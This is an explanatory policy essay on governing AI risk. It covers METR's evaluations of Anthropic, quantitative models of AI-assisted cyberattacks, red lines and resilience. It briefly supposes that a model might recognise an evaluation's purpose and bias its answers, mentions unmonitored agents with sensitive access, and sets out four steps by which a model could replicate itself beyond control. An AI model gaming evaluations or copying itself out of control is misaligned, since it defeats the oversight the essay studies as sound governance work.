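METR, an outside evaluator, had widely varying access to Anthropic across its assessments in the autumn of 2026. The first row of the table describes its unpaid evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

| Assessment | What METR received | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days' access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit it |
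| Misalignment, October | The internal version of the risk report | Redact it or veto publication (it did neither) |
| Speed of research, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |

METR saw the most evidence in November, but that was also when readers could check the least, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential material that might help rival developers progress faster. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to comply with the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy.

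The reason given for the November redactions is plausible, because instructions for speeding up AI research could increase the risk being assessed. But competitors would also value this information, so a company would want to keep it secret even if it posed no danger. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR's agreement reduced this problem by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

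A company that judges a risk intolerable may have to delay a product while its rivals release theirs. Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February partly because a company might be unable to achieve some of the higher-level safeguards on its own. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic said that redefining the safeguards to make them easy to meet would have undermined the policy's purpose. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

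Critics see this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that had cost the company money, such as strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's SB 53.

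Those steps count against the idea that Anthropic always puts revenue first, but they cannot show that its thresholds are in the right place. The change Calvin criticised is also real. A limit that applies only if competitors accept it too may be realistic, but it is a weaker promise than the one companies made in Seoul.

Companies can also fall short of their written policies unintentionally. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anyone who estimated the risk from the written policy during that time would have assumed the filters were on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures from the August report, including one that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that published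 only its thresholds would not have had to mention either problem.

### Common reporting and outside assessment

Companies' safety frameworks are hard to compare because they differ in structure and vocabulary. To make comparison easier, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has asked companies the same questions since February 2025 through a voluntary reporting framework. The framework follows up a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in their Hiroshima Process. Companies describe how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. But companies report on their own practices, and the framework gives them no common limit on risk to report against.

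Commercial secrecy need not prevent one outside evaluator from assessing several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. METR published its findings and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

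Anthropic's policy now requires outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review its risk reports in some circumstances. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members, has had the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Reviews can also lead to changes in the reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the public version to be revised to resemble the second.

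These arrangements depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. After an earlier pilot, METR warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products.

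*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR's reviews from October and November are some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. They don't resolve the problem of authority, because METR could criticise the August report but could not require a better one.

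Amodei compared the proposed evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor can compare the bank's capital with a legal minimum and order the bank to raise more. An evaluator inside an AI company could confirm that the company ran its tests, kept its filters on and reported the results honestly. The 133 million unfiltered exchanges suggest that such checks would be worthwhile. But the evaluator could judge whether a risk is acceptable only by the company's own threshold.

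## Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Tests of a model's abilities do not measure risk, so some researchers try to estimate the harm itself. They trace the steps by which an AI system could cause damage and put a number or a range on each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this combination of detailed scenarios and estimates "risk modeling".

Suppose that, without AI, criminals attack small companies 100 times a year. They succeed 5 percent of the time, and each success costs the victim $2 million:

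100 × 5% × $2 million = $10 million a year

With AI, they attack 150 times a year and succeed 8 percent of the time:

150 × 8% × $2 million = $24 million a year

Justifying the 150 and the 8 percent is harder than doing the multiplication. Researchers have proposed several ways to justify such numbers. Depending on the method, the result is a sum of money, a risk level, or the probability of crossing a limit.

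### From a scenario to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, which graded company frameworks.

The modellers choose scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack. They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. In one example, 20 groups might each attack five times a year without AI, and 25 groups might each attack six times a year with it.

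The attacker's overall chance of success is calculated from the chances of completing each step, much as in an event tree for a reactor. Each percentage below assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 80% |
| Spread to the important machines | 50% | 50% |
| Copy and lock the data | 40% | 40% |
| Cause a costly shutdown | 50% | 50% |
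| Complete all four | 5% | 8% |

In the third step, the modellers estimate the baseline risk without AI from past attacks and expert review. They then choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on hacking benchmarks. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score. An assessor can then enter a new model's score without asking the experts again.

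For each factor, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. They then discuss one another's reasons and estimate again. Asking for the extremes and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them. This produces a spread of possible damages, which the modellers use to estimate the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum.

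If experts estimate the success rate with AI at anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, and agree on everything else, the result ranges from $15 million to $60 million a year. Suppose three experts say 5, 8 and 20 percent. Their average is 11 percent, which gives $33 million, while the middle estimate gives $24 million. If a regulator had set a limit of $30 million, the result would be over the limit using the average but under it using the middle estimate.

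Splitting the risk into factors also shows where a defence would help. If defenders could prevent only the 50 extra attacks, the damage would fall from $24 million to $16 million. If they could only bring the success rate back to 5 percent, it would fall to $15 million.

### Bands instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues aim to estimate many more risks, but more roughly, by adapting a method used in nuclear power and aerospace. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

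Their method is a spreadsheet workbook. The assessor describes the AI system, its safeguards and the period the assessment covers, then goes through four categories: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and works out what harm that would make possible. This step is meant to find dangers that a list of familiar threats would miss.

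Assessors must consider harm that a model could cause through competence, such as planning a theft well, as well as through incompetence, such as misjudging the state of a power plant it helps to run. Ordinary accuracy tests are better at finding incompetence.

For each scenario, the assessor traces the steps from the AI system to the harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. The assessor then applies evidence from other tests to the relevant steps. If a red team got past a safety filter in 30 percent of its attempts, for example, that result is partial evidence of how often criminals would.

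The assessor then chooses one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a fixed table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are some of its entries:

| Chance during the assessment period | 20+ deaths or $200 million+ | 700+ deaths or $7 billion+ | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

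The table gives a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe a score of 9 and a one-in-a-million chance at most a 7, whereas the British toolkit does not separate the two. It also puts 20 deaths in the same band as $200 million in damage, and 700 deaths in the same band as $7 billion, which in effect values a death at $10 million. Because this value judgement is visible, anyone who disagrees with it can see what to change.

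The bands are too wide for the cyber example, though. The lowest one covers damage from $10 million to $200 million, which includes the baseline of $10 million, the estimate of $24 million and the upper figure of $60 million. If the damage is almost certain, all three get a risk level of 4. The experts' disagreement therefore doesn't change the risk level, but neither does the fact that AI has more than doubled the damage.

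If several people assess a system, they make their estimates separately, compare their reasoning where the estimates differ, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. The workbook then produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each group of items. Because only the highest level counts, fifty separate scenarios at level 4 produce the same result as one.

Wisakanto and colleagues were doing initial user testing on an early version of the workbook when they published the paper. They acknowledge that two assessments may not produce exactly the same risk levels, and that a thorough assessment requires a lot of time, expertise and access to the AI system. Reviewers suggested that assessors first practise on calibration exercises, which seems wise because the method requires them to distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

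### What assuming independence hides

Multiplying average values works only if the factors vary independently. Suppose nobody knows how useful the next AI model will be to criminals. There may be 100 or 200 attacks a year, and 4 or 12 percent of them may succeed, with even odds in both cases. The averages are 150 attacks and 8 percent. But a model that makes attacks easier to launch probably also makes them more likely to succeed, so the two factors may rise together.

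| Attacks | Success rate | Damage | Chance if independent | Chance if they rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | $8 million | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 12% | $24 million | 25% | 0% |
| 200 | 4% | $16 million | 25% | 0% |
| 200 | 12% | $48 million | 25% | 50% |
| Expected damage | | | $24 million | $28 million |

The expected damage rises by only a sixth, but the chance of the worst outcome doubles, so a reader who saw only the average would miss most of the difference.

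A risk model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that may be correlated, so going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating 45 correlations would add 45 uncertain numbers, which could do more harm than assuming independence, so there is good reason to keep risk models small.

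The six-step method deals with part of the problem. Experts estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous one succeeded, and the same benchmark scores affect several factors. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the run.

### Bayesian networks and limits

Jackson and colleagues have proposed a method that focuses on the links between factors. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The network uses expert estimates, test results and reports of real attacks to calculate the probability that a threat crosses a limit, which could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

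Suppose a regulator will order an audit if the chance of more than $20 million in damage next year exceeds 25 percent. A very small network might have two causes, the AI model's ability to exploit new software flaws and the strength of companies' defences. Experts supply the chance of crossing the $20 million limit in each case:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| The model can exploit new flaws | 60% | 20% |
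| The model cannot | 10% | 5% |

Defences are equally likely to be weak or strong, and the experts think there is a 30 percent chance that the model has the ability. The overall chance of crossing the limit is then about 17 percent, so there is no audit.

The model then passes a difficult hacking test. A model with the ability would pass 80 percent of the time, and one without it 20 percent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model has the ability:

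(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

After the test result, the chance of crossing the limit rises to 28 percent, and the regulator orders an audit. If every company had strong defences, the chance after the same result would be only 14 percent, and the regulator would not order an audit.

A capability threshold would treat both situations alike. The six-step method also uses a Bayesian network, but it describes particular attacks in detail, whereas this proposal is meant to cover the wider system of attackers and defenders.

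The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but in practice better attacks lead companies to improve their defences, which leads attackers to change their methods. The probability tables also grow quickly as causes are added. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to estimate many of these from very little data.

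### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the six-step method to build nine risk models, with attackers ranging from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state. The last column shows how the estimated annual damage changed when attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

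| Attacker | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher (the largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing and selling access to networks | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Flooding a website with traffic | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
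| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top state cyber unit | Espionage against a weapons contractor | Lower |

The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could do even the hardest benchmark tasks in the study. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. More attackers, more successful attacks and more damage per attack each contributed to the change in some scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

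The two decreases are suspicious. The study's simulated experts, which were AI models, reasoned that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose an attack without AI usually costs $1 million, but one in ten costs $11 million. The average is $2 million. If an estimator says that AI raises the usual cost to $1.2 million but leaves out the rare expensive attacks, the average falls by 40 percent, even though the estimator thinks AI makes a typical attack more expensive. Murray and colleagues found that the range of estimates narrowed in this way in several models.

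The link between benchmark scores and real attacks is also weak. The researchers considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests whether a model can deceive people, so for the phishing scenario, which had the largest increase in the study, the estimators had to infer from hacking tasks how much AI would help with deceptive emails.

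The researchers needed another assumption to turn a score into an input for the models. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI system they knew of had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The conversion is reasonable as a first attempt, but a different rule could have changed the results.

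The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders do not respond with new measures, which makes the estimated risk higher. But the estimates leave out some risks, because the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime and the models count only economic damage. The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date, because they are based on the AI of October 2025, which is far behind what is available now.

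### Human and simulated experts

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine accepted. The nine worked on only one of the scenarios, ransomware against a small company. Even the model for this scenario had ten factors, with five benchmark tasks to consider for each, so each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make per round.

For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the simulation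 multiplied the probabilities and quantities together, the human estimates in some cases produced an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

If the human experts were right, the other eight models may therefore understate the risk. Nobody knows whether they were, because neither group's estimates could be compared with a measured outcome. Some of the human experts appear to have made mistakes. One gave a value a third as high as the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimates for every benchmark task, however difficult. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could do harder tasks than from a less capable one, although it could also do all the easier tasks.

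Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but hope the models can already help with comparisons, such as which attacks deserve attention first. That is plausible when the differences are large, but the two decreases show that even the direction of a result can depend on how the estimators describe their uncertainty.

Researchers can afford to collect thousands of estimates from simulated experts, but not from human ones. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because it uses AI models to judge the danger of AI models. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the exercise and give biased answers. Policymakers may trust human experts more, even if the AI's forecasts are as good.

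### Obstacles that more data would reduce

The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed what holds these methods back. Some of the obstacles come from missing evidence.

Records of attacks are scarce and biased. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped someone exploit a flaw, and sources can give very different figures for the damage an attack caused. Better incident reports would help with all of these problems, but companies would first have to agree to share them, probably in a common format.

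The baseline without AI is also getting harder to measure, because as more criminals use AI for ordinary work, fewer attacks show what they could do without it. In the cyber example, suppose that cheaper stolen passwords would have raised the number of attacks from 100 to 130 even without AI. The baseline would then be $13 million, and AI would account for $11 million of the $24 million in damage instead of $14 million. Old records can't be used to estimate this change, because they date from when stolen passwords cost more. Researchers would need controlled trials in which some participants have AI and others do not.

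Such trials can also test part of a risk model. Suppose a trial found that AI raises attackers' chance of getting into a network from 50 percent to 60 percent, not to 80 percent as the experts thought. The overall success rate would then be 6 percent, and the estimated damage would fall from $24 million to $18 million. The trial would replace one guess with a measurement, but it would not show whether the rest of the model is right.

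More data would also narrow some disagreements among experts. A trial could show which experts are closer to right about how often AI helps novices break into a network, but not about how criminals will use a model that does not exist yet. Few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI might change it. The workshop participants discussed bringing in superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, but did not know whether these forecasters could judge such technical questions.

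### Obstacles that need agreement

Even with good data, researchers would lack an agreed way to model AI risks. They can describe the same attack with a fault tree, an event tree or a Bayesian network, and they do not agree on which suits which AI risk, so two groups could start from the same evidence and produce results that are hard to compare. Cybersecurity at least has a shared catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, that names the steps of an attack, and Murray and colleagues built their models on it. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

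The participants did not want everyone to use one model. Climate scientists and weather forecasters combine several models, and a result is more credible when models with different assumptions agree on it. For AI, researchers would still have to agree on shared terms and on how to combine results that differ.

They would also have to agree on when a risk model is good enough to use. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no records of an AI catastrophe to check a model against. Researchers can still test whether small changes in the inputs change the result a lot, or whether the same factors stay important when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can show that a model is unstable, but a stable model may still be wrong, so somebody has to decide which tests are sufficient for which decisions.

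Finally, no institution has the job of keeping the risk models up to date. The participants generally thought the models should be updated after events such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, as well as on a regular schedule. These updates take staff, money and access to confidential information, and the participants worried that the field had too few resources to keep up.

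The participants discussed several arrangements. AI developers could build the first risk models and independent organisations could check them, as long as no organisation both advised and audited the same developer. A neutral body could collect incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, where companies had been reluctant to report directly to regulators. Legal protection might encourage developers to disclose a danger before they can fix it. An equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could compare the results of different groups, although the participants noted that political pressure has affected that panel and that AI companies would also have strong reasons to apply pressure. These arrangements don't depend on better data, but without them much of the data may never reach the people who build risk models.

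### The dispute over false precision

A figure such as $24 million looks like a measurement even when it is the product of several guesses, and readers may remember it but forget the range from $15 million to $60 million. Adding detail can make this worse. An analyst who split the cyberattack into twelve steps instead of four might report $23.7 million, but if nobody has data on the extra steps, the estimate is no more accurate. Several workshop participants doubted that complex models were worthwhile with the data available, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* accepts that numerical methods are not always feasible or appropriate.

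Wisakanto and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using wide bands and recording the reasons for each choice. Murray and colleagues defend exact figures if they come with a statement of uncertainty. They argue that a claim using a word such as "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and the annual figures show no change, the modellers have to explain why.

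In the cyber example, two experts who expect $15 million and $60 million in damage could both call the increase "significant". Once they write down their numbers, they can see that they agree about the number of attacks and the cost of each successful attack, and disagree only about how often attacks succeed. They can then look for evidence on that question.

But numbers expose only the assumptions that are in the model. If the experts never thought of attacks on hospitals, readers couldn't tell that from the $24 million figure. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A verbal assessment can have the same gap, but it is less likely to look complete.

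How much the experts' disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government is choosing between a defence that halves the attackers' success rate and one that stops a fifth of the attacks. The first prevents more damage whether the success rate is 5 percent or 20 percent, so the government can choose without settling the dispute. The dispute does matter if the government wants to know whether the damage will stay below $30 million a year, because it will do so only if the success rate is below 10 percent, and the experts' range includes rates above and below that.

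## Proposals to act without a full risk estimate

A government that cannot tell whether AI-assisted attacks will cost $15 million or $60 million a year still has to decide what to do about them. Some researchers and campaigners therefore propose measures that do not depend on an agreed estimate. Governments could set limits in advance on what AI may do, or make society better able to withstand harm.

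### Risk and uncertainty

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Assessors face a risk when they can estimate both the likelihood and the severity of a harm, and uncertainty when they cannot reliably estimate one or both. The housing agency can count how often its scanner misreads a form, so it can treat misreading as a risk. It faces uncertainty if it knows that AI models help criminals break into networks but not how many more attacks on benefit agencies will follow.

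The two overlap, because even a wide range can be enough for some decisions. But for some harms, nobody can defend even a range. Régis and colleagues argue that governments cannot just wait for better evidence while people and firms keep adopting AI. According to OECD figures they cite, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, goes further. It argues that risk management may suit older, rule-based software but not generative AI, which keeps adapting and produces endlessly varied results. This seems too sweeping, because an agency can measure how often a generative model ranks a form wrongly even if it cannot predict the model's next answer.

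### The argument that some AI risks are incalculable

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies create so much uncertainty that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome. Sorting such technologies into risk tiers by law gives the false impression that someone has calculated their risk. This fits Ebers's finding that little evidence supports the EU's list of high-risk uses.

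Fry also argues that risk tiers rest on choices that regulators may not acknowledge. To use tiers, a regulator must decide who or what is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, how to assess it, how to sort it into categories, and what each category means for enforcement. Fry uses meat inspection to show how much the choice of who is at risk matters. EU inspectors look at the risk to public health and measure it by bacteria such as salmonella, so an abattoir with clean meat but frequent injuries among its workers could count as low-risk.

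Bacteria are easy to count, so this second argument holds even where a risk can be calculated. Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, where they write that what experts present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that a technical framing favours technical fixes over rights and remedies. Fry thinks these choices reproduce existing inequalities, but wants to develop the risk-based model further, with more responsive regulation and several regulatory instruments.

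Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it is possible to put a figure on an unprecedented harm. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A price does not show that anyone knows the true probability, but the exercise could at least produce estimates of severity, such as the cost of an attack that stopped all housing benefits for a month.

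### Deriving an intolerable-risk threshold

Raman and colleagues want governments and developers to set limits before a model can cause severe harm. They accept "good, not perfect" thresholds and would rather err on the side of safety than wait for reliable estimates.

To derive a threshold, an assessor starts with a scenario, such as a terrorist using a model to prepare a biological attack. The assessor then chooses a base case, usually what the terrorist could do with the internet and scientific literature alone. Raman and colleagues warn against comparing a new model only with other models, especially if the developer will release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it as it could a model that runs only on its own servers.

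The threshold is a "substantial" increase over the base case, meaning more than a detectable one. This leaves a margin before the danger becomes severe. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would also ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, because attackers can get around nearly all safeguards.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise novices' success rate on a test task by at most 10 percentage points. In each of two trials of different sizes, 5 percent of volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 10 percent succeed when they also have the model.

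| Volunteers in each group | Measured increase | 95% confidence interval | Average below the limit? | Upper end below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | −2 to 12 points | Yes | No |
| 400 | 5 points | 1 to 9 points | Yes | Yes |

Raman and colleagues let developers compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the limit. If the interval includes the limit, they recommend a larger trial. A Canadian department can benefit from knowing less by leaving risk questions unanswered, but a developer that uses the upper end cannot.

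The 10 points in this example are made up, and Raman and colleagues do not supply a real figure. One of their sample thresholds is a model that speeds up AI development by "y%", with a "z%" increase in the likelihood that humans lose control. Filling in z would require the kind of probability estimate that is missing. They also say that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it, but their samples are not yet that specific.

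They want government regulators, not companies, to decide how much harm is acceptable. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### Red lines and their precedents

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. It defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The campaign calls for clear prohibitions, ways to verify compliance and an independent oversight body.

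It gives examples but endorses no list, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats. Participants at its workshops repeatedly named the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. They agreed on subjects, which is easier than agreeing on limits. In the month of the deadline, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) still called for a conversation about whether to put the most dangerous abilities off limits.

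The idea of a red line comes partly from weapons law. Jackson and colleagues note that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as categorically intolerable, so states must prohibit them rather than manage them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the chemical agents that states declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is good evidence that rivals can agree on a ban, but weaker evidence that they could enforce one on AI, because inspectors can weigh a chemical but cannot tell what a model is able to do by examining the computer that stores it.

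Hazardous industries offer a different precedent. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly weigh risk against the technology's benefits to decide how much is acceptable, and companies must then show that they comply. American reactor operators, for example, must keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the frequency of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1,000,000.

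AI developers lack the failure data to show that they meet such a limit, but governments could still copy this division of labour by setting the criterion themselves. Several industries got their limits only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

### Testing one red line

One of the campaign's examples would ban AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". An inspector checking whether a company had broken this ban would have to settle several questions.

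| Words in the ban | What the inspector must find out |
|---|---|
| Capable | How often the model succeeds, and in how many attempts |
| Replicating | Whether copying the files is enough, or the copy must also run and survive attempts to stop it |
| Significantly improving | How much better the model becomes, and compared with what |
| Without explicit human authorization | Whether an instruction such as "make the training code faster" counts as permission |

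Suppose replication takes four steps: gaining access to an outside computer, copying the model there, starting the copy and keeping it running for a week. If the model has a 50 percent chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before, it succeeds in about 6 percent of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but a hundred attempts will probably include several successes. The ban does not specify how many attempts a test should allow or what success rate makes a model "capable".

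Raman and colleagues accept self-replication as a possible red line but would set the threshold several levels earlier. An inspector might act once a model can complete the first two steps toward it. That adds a margin of safety, but someone must decide which steps count as an early warning.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. For example, a ban on completing the four steps would be easy to test, but a model could speed up AI research dangerously without copying itself.

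*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives prohibitions priority over a system's performance, but accepts that nobody can mechanically apply words such as "harm" and "human control". Designers would have to break them down into verifiable rules, including limits on tolerable risk, so applying the prohibitions would still require the missing acceptance criterion.

Companies may also try to avoid detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a cheat would exploit the weakest check. If inspectors would detect hidden training runs 95 percent of the time, undeclared copies of a model 90 percent of the time and altered test results 40 percent of the time, a cheat who could use any of the three would alter the results and have a 40 percent chance of being caught, however good the other checks are.

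The best reply to these objections is that many bans don't require testing a model's ability. Another of the campaign's examples would forbid states to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Inspectors would need access to very secret systems, but they would only have to establish who or what can give the order. The EU's bans on social scoring and on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet don't require such tests either. However, its ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause "significant harm", so someone must still judge how serious the harm is.

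Governments already ban uses of AI more often than capabilities or outcomes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the bans on uses were in binding law, and about half specified a way to detect violations. However, a ban on a use does little against a model that escapes its developer's control, because nobody has chosen to use it that way.

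A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company that judges risk case by case, under pressure to release a model, can argue about whether a risk is "low". It has less room to argue about a numerical limit on ability that it did not choose, even a crude one.

### Reducing vulnerability

Three researchers wrote *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide starts by considering what a harm would damage. As Régis and colleagues describe it, the guide proposes that governments reduce society's weak points, limit how far harm can spread and stay able to adapt as they learn more. CETaS and CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) had already urged the British government to build resilience to AI risks.

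Suppose 300 housing agencies use ranking systems built on the same general-purpose model, and each agency gets about 200 applications a week. An update makes the model ignore parts of any form written in a second language. If every agency installs the update on the same day and nobody notices the fault for four weeks, the faulty systems will rank 240,000 applications.

The agencies could reduce their weak points by keeping enough trained caseworkers to rank urgent applications without the system. To limit the spread of harm, they could install each update in 30 agencies first and wait four weeks before installing it in the rest. The faulty system would then rank 24,000 applications. To stay able to adapt, they could compare rankings by language every week and include in their contracts the right to return to the previous version. If they noticed the fault after one week, the number would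 fall to 6,000.

None of this requires an estimate of how often updates go wrong. The trained caseworkers would also help if the vendor went bankrupt or criminals shut down the system, so the agencies don't need to predict which of these will happen. They do need to know what they depend on, and asking vendors which models they use may be the only way to find out.

### Choosing what to protect

Resilience costs money, and no government can pay for every possible safeguard. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts the mitigations in its database by who should act, when and against which risk. That makes suitable measures easier to find, but a government still has to decide which to fund. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, reports continuing disagreement about how likely AI risks are and how best to reduce them.

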